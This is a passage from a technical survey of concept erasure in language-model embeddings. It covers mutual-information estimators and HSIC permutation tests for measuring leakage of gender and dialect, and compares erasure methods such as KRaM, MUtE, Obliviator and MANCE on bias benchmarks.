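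Information can also remain when accuracy doesn't rise. In the version of DIAL-Sentiment that Simai and colleagues use, 63.1% of tweets are in Standard American English. Suppose an erased vector puts the probability of Standard American English at 51% for half of the tweets and 75.2% for the other half. The best guess is Standard American English for every tweet, so no probe beats 63.1%, yet the vectors hold 0.046 bits about dialect. Cross-entropy would detect this leak, so it is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

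### MINE and InfoNCE

Neural estimators extend the same approach to variables that aren't class labels. Older estimators often rely on distances to nearest neighbours, which Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, note are often biased for high-dimensional data. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed training a network instead. Their method, MINE, uses a bound that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved. For any function $T(r,z)$ for which the averages are finite,

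$$I(R;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[T(R,Z)] - \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(R,Z')}\big],$$

where $Z'$ is a label drawn independently of $R$. To see why, take the distribution of the mismatched pairs $(R,Z')$ and reweight it in proportion to $e^T$. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of the real pairs from this reweighted distribution, so it can't be negative. It is zero when $T$ is the log of $P(Z=z \mid R=r)/P(Z=z)$, up to a constant. MINE searches for that function:

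1. Draw a batch of real pairs $(r_i, z_i)$.
2. Draw a second batch of labels and attach them to the same vectors, which imitates independence.
3. Average $T$ over the real pairs, and subtract the log of the average of $e^T$ over the mismatched ones.
4. Adjust the network that computes $T$ to increase this number, and repeat.

In example (a), where $R$ determines a fair coin flip $Z$, let $T$ be $c$ when the label fits the vector and 0 otherwise. Half the mismatched pairs still fit by chance, so the bound is $c - \ln\big((e^c+1)/2\big)$. It is 0.57 nats for $c=2$ and 0.686 for $c=5$, and approaches the true value, $\ln 2 = 0.693$, as $c$ grows.

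In Belghazi and colleagues' tests on Gaussian variables, MINE and a nearest-neighbour estimator both matched the true mutual information between two scalar variables, but MINE was clearly more accurate for 20-dimensional variables. They also prove that MINE converges to the true value with enough data and a suitable network. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) adds that MINE is a proven lower bound on mutual information only in the limit of large samples. On a finite sample, a flexible network can fit chance patterns and overestimate the mutual information, while a simple one may miss real dependence.

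The other common estimator, InfoNCE, applies the Donsker–Varadhan bound separately at each value of $R$, as *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) explains. For a class label this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T(R,Z)] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sum_j P(Z=j)\,e^{T(R,j)}\Big],$$

which is exactly the probe bound for a classifier with $q(j \mid r)$ proportional to $P(Z=j)\,e^{T(r,j)}$. The only difference from MINE is that the log comes before the average over $R$. The average of a log is never more than the log of the average, so with the same $T$ this bound is at least as high as MINE's. For a class label with known frequencies, then, MINE has no advantage over an ordinary probe.

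InfoNCE replaces the sum over classes with an average over the labels in a batch of $n$ pairs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{e^{T(r_i,z_i)}}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{T(r_i,z_j)}}.$$

The denominator includes the correct pair, so no term can exceed $\ln n$. In example (a), even a perfect $T$ averages 0.5 bits with batches of two, because both labels are the same half the time. With batches of 100, the average is 0.99 bits, compared with the true value of 1 bit.

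### Which limits matter for a class label

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that MINE can be extremely noisy. Even with the optimal $T$, the average of $e^T$ over $n$ mismatched pairs has a variance of at least $(e^I-1)/n$, with $I$ in nats. If $I$ is 10 nats and $n$ is 10,000, the standard deviation of this average is at least 1.48, while its true value is 1.

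For a class label this isn't a serious problem. With $T$ equal to the log of $P(Z=z \mid R=r)/P(Z=z)$, the variance is

$$\frac1n\left(\sum_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[P(Z=j \mid R)^2\big]}{P(Z=j)} - 1\right) \;\le\; \frac{k-1}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because the square of a probability is at most the probability, and $P(Z=j \mid R)$ averages to $P(Z=j)$. With two classes and 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation is at most 0.01. The $\ln n$ cap on InfoNCE is also not a problem here, since $H(Z)$ is at most 1 bit for two classes and 4.8 bits for 28 occupations.

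McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any procedure that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ samples. If the estimate is at most the true value with 99% probability for every distribution, then for $N \ge 50$ it is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with probability at least 96%, however large the true value is. This is because, when mutual information is large, rare or unrepeated values carry most of it. A sample of $N$ values without repeats looks the same whether there are a few times $N^2$ equally likely values or astronomically many, so a reliable lower bound can be no larger than the smaller number allows. They also found an error in the theorem about how many samples MINE needs. The correct number grows exponentially, not polynomially, with the range of values that $T$ can take.

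With 5,000 samples, we can guarantee at most 32 bits of mutual information, far more than the entropy of any label in these benchmarks. The limit matters when measuring how much information $R$ keeps about $X$, the other half of the erasure problem. That could be hundreds of bits, but even with all 393,423 biographies we could guarantee no more than 44.

Song and Ermon tested on images whether estimators respect three basic properties of mutual information: it is zero under independence, processing never increases it, and two independent copies of a pair contain twice as much as one. No estimator passed all three tests. The methods that model the distributions of the images did badly when the information was low, and failed the independence test. This matters for measuring leakage because the information is low after erasure. An auditor can check for this failure by shuffling the labels,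 retraining the estimator from scratch and seeing whether the estimate on fresh data is close to zero. Such checks are worthwhile because, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) warns, an estimator's settings can change the scientific conclusion.

### Upper bounds need assumptions

Certifying erasure requires an upper bound on the leakage. If $R$ is continuous, no method can guarantee a bound below $H(Z)$ without assumptions about the distribution.

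Suppose $Z$ is a fair coin flip independent of $R$. Divide the space of vectors into cells so small that $n$ sampled vectors almost certainly land in $n$ different cells, and give each cell a permanent label by flipping a coin. If $Z$ were instead the label of the cell containing $R$, then $R$ would determine $Z$ and the mutual information would be 1 bit. But the labels in the sample would still look like $n$ independent coin flips. So a procedure that returns "less than 1 bit" for 90% of samples when $Z$ and $R$ are independent must also return it about 90% of the time, on average, across all possible labelings. For at least one labeling, it is wrong about 90% of the time.

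A network is unlikely to encode gender with labels that change from one tiny cell to the next, but ruling this out is an assumption about the network that we can't justify from the sample.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose an upper bound whose assumption is that one knows the conditional probabilities. In the notation used here, it is

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(Z \mid R)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(Z' \mid R)],$$

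with $Z'$ again an independent draw. It compares how likely the true label is, given $R$, with how likely a random label is. Subtracting $I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}[\log P(Z \mid R)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(Z)]$ leaves the gap

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Z') - \log P(Z' \mid R)\big].$$

For each class $j$, $P(Z=j)$ is the average of $P(Z=j \mid R)$ over $R$. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero only under independence.

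When dependence is weak, the CLUB upper bound is about twice the true mutual information. For example, with two equally common classes, if $R$ moves the probability of a class to 60% or 40%, the mutual information is 0.029 bits and CLUB gives 0.058. If $R$ moves it to 90% or 10%, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and CLUB gives 1.27, so the label's entropy of 1 bit is a tighter upper bound. CLUB is infinite if a class ever has zero probability given $R$.

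The more serious problem is that $P(Z \mid R)$ is unknown for real vectors. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a trained classifier $q$, and state that the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. In example (a), logistic regression learns nothing and always outputs 50%, so both terms are equal and the estimate is 0, although the true mutual information is 1 bit.

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the average KL divergence between the true class probabilities and $q$ is at most $\varepsilon$, learned CLUB is either a valid upper bound on the mutual information or within $\varepsilon$ of it. But this divergence is the cross-entropy of $q$ minus $H(Z \mid R)$, which is exactly the gap between the probe's lower bound and the mutual information, so one must already know the mutual information to know $\varepsilon$. Learned CLUB may be a reasonable quantity to minimise in training,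 which is what it was designed for, but it can't certify an upper bound.

Sometimes the relevant conditional distribution is known by design. If an eraser adds noise from a known distribution, then for any reference distribution $s$ that one chooses,

$$I(R;Z) \;\le\; I(R;X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(R \mid X)\,\Vert\,s\big)\big].$$

This upper bound is valid, but it limits all information about the input, not just information about the concept. Certifying a leak below 0.01 bits this way requires keeping less than 0.01 bits about the original vector.

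### The HSIC permutation test

A *permutation test* avoids estimating information and asks only whether the sample looks different from what independence would produce. The usual version for erased vectors uses HSIC:

1. Compute HSIC on $n$ held-out examples.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and compute HSIC again. Shuffling keeps every vector and the class shares, but breaks any link between them.
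3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for instance 500.
4. Count the shuffles whose HSIC is at least as high as the original. The *p-value* is this count plus one, divided by 501.
5. Reject independence if the p-value is at most 0.05.

If $R$ and $Z$ are independent, every order of the labels is equally likely, so the original value is equally likely to have any rank among the 501 values. The test therefore rejects wrongly at most 5% of the time, for any kernel and any sample size. This requires examples that are independent of each other and were not used to train the eraser, because an eraser trained to make HSIC small on certain examples will naturally pass a test on them.

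The shuffles are needed because the HSIC estimate is positive even under independence. For two equally common classes and a bandwidth at the median distance, the estimate under independence averages about 0.0002 with 1,000 examples and 0.00004 with 5,000. Real dependence adds an amount that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so it is easier to detect in a larger sample.

Example (a) shows how much sample size matters even when $R$ determines $Z$ completely. Suppose there are eight inputs, four in each class. $R$ is 0 for all four in one class, and in the other it is 1 for two inputs and $-1$ for two. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, HSIC is 0.044. Of the 70 ways to assign the labels, 14 give at least 0.044, including 12 that put both copies of $+1$ in one class and both copies of $-1$ in the other. The p-value is therefore 14/70, or 0.20, and the test doesn't reject independence. With twice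 as many inputs in the same proportions, 142 of 12,870 assignments reach 0.044, and the p-value falls to 0.011.

### Test results on erased tweets

Simai and colleagues ran this test on the output of their conditional autoencoder, with a Gaussian kernel on the vectors, one-hot labels and 500 shuffles. For each sample size they drew 20 non-overlapping subsamples of held-out tweets. These are the numbers of subsamples, out of 20, in which the test rejected independence from dialect:

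| Dataset | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | Unedited BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Mention | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | Unedited BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The eraser clearly removed much of the vectors' dependence on dialect, since 1,000 tweets always sufficed to detect dialect in the unedited vectors and never did afterwards. But the rejections in the last column rule out full independence. If the edited vectors were independent of dialect, the test would reject on about one subsample in 20. The probability of four or more rejections in 20 would be 1.6%, and the probability of ten or more would be about one in a hundred million. Simai and colleagues also conclude that some dependence remains and takes thousands of samples to detect. The 20 subsamples of 5,000 contain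 100,000 tweets, and a single test on all of them would almost certainly reject independence on both datasets.

HSIC on held-out data also fell after erasure, by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment. These figures are cautious because they divide the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the unedited vectors by the upper end of one for the erased vectors. HSIC sums squared covariances, so the typical covariance between a kernel feature and the dialect label fell by less, a factor of about nine on DIAL-Mention and eight on DIAL-Sentiment.

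The confidence interval puts an upper limit on HSIC, which a sample can't do for mutual information. This works because a Gaussian kernel only takes values between 0 and 1, so no rare event can dominate the average. However, the limit covers only dependence that the kernel detects easily. As the earlier examples showed, a full bit of mutual information can remain when HSIC is close to zero.

### Different probes find different leaks

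Simai and colleagues' main probe is a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the strongest in their search. Much earlier work used a single hidden layer of 100 units, which would probably have underestimated the leak. To check that their results don't depend on this choice, they attacked the erased vectors with three other probes:

- a four-layer network;
- a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which separates the classes linearly in the kernel's feature space;
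- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each vector the commonest label among the training vectors closest to it.

The table shows how often each predicted the concept correctly. The numbers in brackets are lower bounds on mutual information, in bits, given by Fano's inequality.

| Probe | Gender, Bias in Bios | Dialect, DIAL-Mention | Dialect, DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
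| Four-layer network | 55.6% (0.005) | 52.9% (0.002) | 64.1% (0.008) |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% (0.001) | 56.0% (0.010) | 63.8% (0.006) |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% (0.009) | 57.3% (0.015) | 62.4% (none) |

On DIAL-Mention, the nearest-neighbour probe's gain over guessing is more than twice the network's, and it raises the lower bound about sixfold. The network's result alone would suggest that erasure had almost succeeded. On DIAL-Sentiment, the network does better, and the nearest-neighbour probe does worse than a constant guess. No family of probes is strongest on every dataset, so a single probe's failure is weak evidence of erasure.

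Training against HSIC may explain why nearest neighbours did well on DIAL-Mention. The kernel gives most weight to broad, smooth differences between the classes, so the eraser removes those first. It may leave small clusters of tweets in the same dialect, which a nearest-neighbour classifier can find but a network tends to smooth over.

Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on the choice of probe. This seems fair for their comparison with other erasers, which leave more of the concept or lose more of the task. It is less convincing about how much dialect remains in DIAL-Mention, where the measured gain ranges from 2.8 to 7.2 points. Reporting the best of several probes also raises the result slightly by chance. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the probe on one held-out set and measuring its accuracy on another.

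On 1,000 fresh tweets, the nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy of 57.3% would be 4.6 standard errors above that of always guessing the largest class. If both experiments used the same erased vectors, the probe would therefore almost always detect the leak in a sample of this size, whereas the HSIC permutation test never did. The probe has the advantage of a separate training set, while the HSIC test uses only the 1,000 tweets. But when labelled training data is plentiful, a good probe can be the more sensitive test.

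### When failing to reject means something

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects when a leak of a given kind and size is present. One can't interpret a failure to reject without knowing the power. Had Simai and colleagues stopped at 1,000 tweets, they would have had 20 passes out of 20 on both datasets and could easily have reported independence, which the larger samples show would have been wrong. Zero rejections in 20 attempts mean only that the power against the remaining leak was probably below 14%, since at a higher power the probability of 20 passes in a row would be below 5%.

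Power is easy to calculate for a test based on a fixed probe. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the test rejects when the accuracy on $n$ new examples is too high to be chance at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of rejecting, it needs roughly the following numbers of examples:

| True accuracy of the probe | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 57.3% | 290 |
| 52.9% | 1,800 |
| 51% | 15,500 |
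| 50.1% | 1.5 million |

The number of test examples needed to detect a probe's gain over guessing grows with the inverse square of that gain. Finding no significant gain on 2,000 examples is therefore decent evidence that this probe's accuracy is below 53%, but almost no evidence that it is below 51%.

One can measure the HSIC test's power by adding a known dependence to data that has none. This involves shuffling the labels to break any link with the vectors, shifting the vectors of one class by a small known amount, and counting how often the test rejects independence. Repeating this with different shift sizes shows the smallest shift the test reliably detects at a given sample size. If the test then does not reject independence on the real data, a dependence of that form and size is unlikely.

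A test that detects planted shifts well can still miss leaks of other forms. In the earlier example with 20 random signs, HSIC is so small that the test would reject about 5% of the time at any feasible sample size, just as it does under independence. Yet a single threshold on the sum of the signs would reveal the leak with about 200 examples.

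## Erasure methods that minimise these measures, and their results

LEACE uses a formula, but nonlinear erasers have none for reaching independence, so they have to search for it step by step. Most of the recent methods aim at the same kind of independence but preserve information in different ways, which seems to explain much of the difference in their results.

### Adversarial training and KRaM

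In adversarial training, a probe learns to predict the concept from $R$, and an eraser learns to make the probe fail. The eraser in effect minimises that probe's lower bound on mutual information, so the concept may remain in $R$ in a form the probe can't detect. Simai and colleagues cite 2018 work by Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg, in which classifiers trained afterwards could still recover demographic attributes from vectors on which the adversary had failed.

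KRaM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2023, needs no adversary. It uses a *rate-distortion* function, roughly the number of bits needed to store a vector with an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$:

$$\text{rate}(R) = \tfrac12\log_2\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbb{E}[RR^\top]\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The rate grows as the vectors spread out in more directions. KRaM pushes inputs with similar concept labels apart, which raises the rate within each class, while trying to retain the other information.

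The rate has a formula, which is an advantage over mutual-information estimators. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider those estimators often biased in high dimensions. If every class is Gaussian with mean zero and $\varepsilon$ is small, the rate of all vectors together minus the average rate within classes is an upper bound on $I(R;Z)$. Without those assumptions the bound can fail, because the rate depends only on averages of products of two coordinates. For example, if $R$ is always 1 in one class and −1 in the other, the difference in rates is zero even though $R$ identifies the class.

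KRaM also handles continuous concepts such as age, which most later methods don't. But it can make the vectors much less useful for other tasks. Akbari and colleagues found that on GPT-2's vectors for the biographies, KRaM and its predecessor FaRM reduced the accuracy of occupation prediction to near chance.

### Matching the class distributions

Representations are independent of a class label when they have the same distribution in every class, so an erasure method can aim to match these distributions directly. Lowering HSIC has essentially the same goal, since it moves the classes' average kernel features together.

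*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the class distributions indistinguishable. Keeping fewer dimensions gives stronger erasure.

A projection is enough in example (b), where $Z$ records whether two signs agree. Keeping only the first sign gives full independence and retains 1 bit about $X$, the most that any independent representation can keep. Example (a), where one class is at 0 and the other at ±1, has only one dimension, so a projection keeps either everything or nothing. For real vectors, equal distributions require equal covariances, so the earlier limit of 384 out of 768 dimensions for two classes usually applies here too.

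Saillenfest's MUtE (September 2026) gives each class its own invertible map to a shared distribution, the standard normal in every dimension:

1. Rotate all the vectors in the same way, to line up with the directions in which one class varies most. The classes take turns.
2. In each coordinate, find each value's rank within its own class and replace it with the standard normal value of the same rank.
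3. Repeat until the class distributions match.

In the earlier example, men average 2 with standard deviation 1 and women average 1 with standard deviation 2. If both groups are Gaussian, erasure moves both a man at 1 and a woman at −1 to −1. Each erased vector corresponds to one man and one woman in this way, so applying the women's map in reverse turns the man at 1 into a woman at −1, the same result as MiMiC's.

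Infinitely many sets of maps would make the classes match, including some that pair female nurses with male surgeons. Saillenfest chooses among them by assuming that a concept mostly shifts vectors in one direction. MUtE's first step moves every class's median to zero, so the pairing mainly follows the line between the class centres.

MUtE fits its maps using the true labels, but new inputs have no labels, so a classifier has to determine which map to apply. A misclassified input gets the wrong map and ends up in the wrong place. Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and means 2.35 apart. The best classifier is then right 88% of the time, like the dialect probe on the tweets. An input from the higher class that falls just below the boundary gets the lower class's map, which shifts it up instead of down. After one round, a probe that checks only whether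 the output is positive is right 61% of the time, compared with 50% if every input were classified correctly.

Later rounds refit the maps to the changed distributions, which can reduce the leak. But Saillenfest shows that a penalty for misclassified inputs reduces each round's progress, so the classes need not converge to the same distribution. On two artificial datasets, twenty rounds reduced probe accuracy from 94% and 81% to chance, although the misclassified points moved roughly opposite to the correct direction.

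Saillenfest reports these results for BERT's vectors in Bias in Bios. The gap is the same measure of gender bias as before. The last column gives the best possible accuracy at guessing gender from the predicted occupation alone, with equal numbers of men and women. It is calculated from the reported differences between the occupations that a classifier predicts for men and for women.

| | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Gender guessed from predicted occupation |
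|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 80.0% | 0.164 | 64.3% |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 57.9% |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 57.1% |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 59.8% |

MUtE keeps far more about occupation than the two rate-distortion methods. But Saillenfest also reports that gender probes fall to the majority-class baseline after MUtE, and the last column contradicts this. If $R$ were independent of gender, the predicted occupations would be too, and the figure would be 50%. Even with the real proportions of men and women, the predicted occupation identifies gender at least 56% of the time, against less than 54% for always guessing "man". The gender probe probably missed information that the occupation classifier picked up as a by-product. (This calculation treats the reported difference, 0.572 before editing, as a sum over the 28 occupations. That fits Akbari and colleagues' average of 0.0204 per occupation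 for the same vectors.)

On word vectors, MUtE preserved the correlation between vector similarities and human judgements (0.71, compared with 0.70 before editing), while FaRM reduced it to 0.53 and KRaM to 0.33. On the tweets, sentiment accuracy was lowest after MUtE, at 71.0%, compared with 73.3% after FaRM and 73.1% after KRaM.

### Obliviator

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, uses HSIC both to remove the concept and to preserve everything else. At round $i$, it trains a small neural network to minimise

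$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z) - \tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X) - \tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X^{(i)}) - \tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Y).$$

Here $X$ is the original vector, $X^{(i)}$ is the input to this round, and $Y$ is the task label, such as occupation. The last term is included only when task labels are available, and it then dominates because its weight is 4 and the other two weights are at most 0.05.

The second half of each round makes the remaining information easier for the next network to use. It takes random Fourier features of the network's output and, among the combinations that have zero covariance with the concept, finds those that covary most strongly with $X$, $X^{(i)}$ and $Y$. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The strongest combinations become the input to the next round.

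When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the eigenvalue step, the accuracy for gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete. With a deeper network, neural probes could no longer predict gender better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel still reached about 80%. The neural probes reached about the same accuracy once the eigenvalue step had compressed the vectors, so the network had only made gender hard for them to learn.

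On versions of BERT fine-tuned on each task, with task labels available, Obliviator reduced probe accuracy to close to chance. The best earlier method left it 12 percentage points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 13 on DIAL-Sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios. On frozen BERT without task labels, the best earlier methods left it 12, 9 and 8 points above chance on the same datasets.

Task labels also reduced the loss of utility, especially late in the process. Akbari and colleagues explain that without the labels, the task is only one of many things $X$ encodes, and HSIC may give it little weight. On frozen BERT, the labels helped more with DIAL-Mention, which has two task classes, than with the 28 occupations, which probably account for more of the variation in the vectors.

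Obliviator reduced the gender gap in Bias in Bios from 0.157 to 0.046. The average difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have each occupation fell much less, from 0.0204 to 0.0147. By the same calculation as for MUtE, someone could still use the predicted occupation to guess gender correctly 60.3% of the time in a group with equal numbers of men and women. If these figures describe the final vectors, Obliviator doesn't make them independent of gender either.

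**Skewed data.** Akbari and colleagues also tested what happens when the concept and the task are correlated in the data. They used DeepMoji's vectors for DIAL-Sentiment without task labels. In the 80% condition, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure:

| Dialect accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
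|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

With balanced data, erasing nearly all of the dialect information costs less than one point of sentiment accuracy. At 80% skew it costs almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC, since the skewed sample misrepresents the true dependence. That is correct if the true population is balanced, but a larger sample with the same skew wouldn't help. Suppose happy tweets have the same distribution of $R$ in both dialects, $h$, and sad tweets have the distribution $s$. Independence from dialect in the skewed data requires

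$$0.8h + 0.2s = 0.2h + 0.8s,$$

so $h = s$, and $R$ contains nothing about sentiment. The only alternative is to encode sentiment differently in the two dialects. He and colleagues' argument about class means thus extends to whole distributions. Anyone who can collect balanced data for training the eraser should do so.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) keep HSIC for removing the concept but not for preserving the rest. An encoder $e$ turns the vector into a code of 512 numbers, $R = e(X)$, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the vector from the code and the concept label. They train both to minimise

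$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - d(R,Z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z).$$

The decoder already receives $Z$, so the encoder can leave it out of the code, which in the ideal case reaches the limit of $H(X \mid Z)$ bits derived earlier. The encoder works on unlabelled inputs, and training needs no task labels.

The table compares the two methods' occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios when probes recover gender about equally often from their vectors. Most of the values are approximate readings from curves.

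| Model | Gender accuracy | Conditional autoencoder | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, that is 18 points more than Obliviator without task labels and 13 more than with them. The lead is smaller on the tweets. On DIAL-Mention, the autoencoder only matches Obliviator with task labels, and on DIAL-Sentiment it does better when little dialect information remains.

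On BERT, training for 500 epochs instead of 200 lowered gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7%, but it also lowered occupation accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%. The correlation between the two labels isn't enough by itself to cause a loss of occupation accuracy this large. If men's and women's true occupations differ as much as the predictions on unedited vectors do, a representation independent of gender could still allow up to 87% occupation accuracy, and the unedited vectors give only about 80%. The rest of the loss must come from how BERT mixes the two kinds of information or from how the eraser separates them.

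**Removing with HSIC, preserving without it.** An HSIC of zero means independence under any characteristic kernel, but the best way to reach a high HSIC depends on the kernel. A small example with linear kernels shows the problem. Let $X = (3s, t)$, where $s$ and $t$ are independent fair signs, and let $R$ be one number between −1 and 1. There are two obvious candidates:

| | HSIC with $X$ | Information about $X$ |
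|---|---|---|
| $R = s$ | 9 | 1 bit |
| $R = (2s+t)/3$ | 4.1 | 2 bits |

The second candidate takes four different values, so a decoder can rebuild $X$ exactly. The first candidate still has the best possible HSIC score, because HSIC gives more weight to covariance with the large coordinate. If $t$ is the occupation, the first candidate loses it. The second candidate is better by reconstruction error. Squared error also gives large coordinates more weight when some information must be discarded, but discarding information that could have been kept never reduces it.

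Nor does training against HSIC guarantee complete removal, since the permutation tests still detected dialect in the autoencoder's output.

The theorem behind this method assumes that the remaining content $U$ is independent of $Z$. In the biographies, $U$ can't include occupation itself, because occupation is correlated with gender.

Simai and colleagues relax the assumption in a simulation. They draw three independent standard normal numbers as the content. The concept has four equally common classes, and a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the class depends on the first number. At $\alpha = 0$ the class is random, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the quartile that the first number falls in. A fixed function maps the content and the class to a vector of 16 numbers.

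Probes could not recover the class better than chance at any $\alpha$. The second and third numbers stayed almost perfectly recoverable. Only the first became gradually harder to recover as $\alpha$ increased, and most of its information remained up to $\alpha = 0.5$. Changing the class while keeping the content also became less accurate. Its squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.206, still below the error of about 1.5 from leaving the vector unchanged.

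The theorem's assumption still holds at $\alpha = 1$ if $U$ contains the first number's rank within its quarter instead of the number itself. This rank is independent of the class, and the rank and class together determine the number exactly. But the rank alone is a poor predictor of the number, because no code independent of the class can explain more than about 11% of the number's variance. For continuous vectors one can nearly always construct an independent $U$ like this, as MUtE does, so the important question is whether it contains the content that people want to use.

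The objective itself also doesn't prevent the code from pairing female nurses with male surgeons, since a decoder that receives gender as an input can undo the swap. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which probably discourages this, and the high occupation accuracy suggests it mostly doesn't happen.

A code that supports a good occupation probe can still be unsuitable for use inside a language model. The code's 512 numbers can't directly replace the model's own vectors, so one has to pass them through the decoder first. When Simai and colleagues did this at every word Qwen2.5-7B generated, the text became unusable. Its *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the text fits the unedited model's predictions, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original concept value did similar damage, so reconstruction errors were the cause. A code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more word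 positions, lowered the perplexity to 10.9.

### MANCE

MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues introduced in July 2026, minimises no overall measure of dependence. It repeatedly trains a probe and moves each vector so as to weaken the probe's signal, as in adversarial training. What is new is the restriction on the moves. Avitan and colleagues assume that the vectors a network really produces lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, called a *manifold*. An edit that leaves this surface may damage other information, so MANCE tries to stay on it:

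1. Find the nearest unedited vectors to the current one, and the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface locally.
2. Compute the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. Keep only the part that lies along the surface, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary widely.
3. Reduce the vector's component in the resulting direction. Limit the distance moved to a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
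4. Repeat for every vector, and retrain the probe every eight rounds.

Two optional stages can run before the computationally intensive search. MANCE+ runs LEACE first, and MANCE++ runs LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. The search then only has to remove the concept information that remains after these simple moment-based steps.

Avitan and colleagues ran 119 settings. In 39 of them, they erase gender, safety or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from the middle layers of 13 language models. In the other 80, they use CLIP, an image network, on photographs of faces and erase each of 40 attributes twice, once while trying to preserve the five attributes most correlated with it and once while trying to preserve the five least correlated.

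Each eraser may lose up to a fixed amount of accuracy on the other attributes, and the reported result is its smallest leak within that limit. The table gives the average leak in the 39 language settings, in percentage points above the majority-class baseline, with the number of settings that stayed within the limit in brackets. The full-space version uses the same first stages as MANCE++ but moves vectors freely.

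| | Budget: 1 point | 3 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| Full-space version | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 9.8 (33) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) | 1.6 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) | 0.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) |

At the tightest budget, most of the improvement from MANCE to MANCE++ comes from adding LEACE, so even a nonlinear eraser benefits from a linear first stage. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because occupation had to be preserved. With a budget of 5 points, MANCE++ came within half a point of chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. Sycophancy was easy to erase, and linear methods were enough.

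These results may understate the leak. Avitan and colleagues measure it at every step on the test data and report the step closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, a probe's accuracy varies by about a percentage point by chance, so choosing among several steps can produce a 0.0 even when a small leak remains. The probes are also trained on only 7,200 examples, and the permutation tests showed that some leaks take thousands of examples to detect. The image settings have only 300 test images each.

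The figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent. In one table, it stays within the 1-point budget in all 39 settings and leaks 4.3 points on average. In another, it stays within the budget in only 13 settings, with no leak. The text supports the second table, describing Obliviator as erasing completely but often damaging the other attributes.

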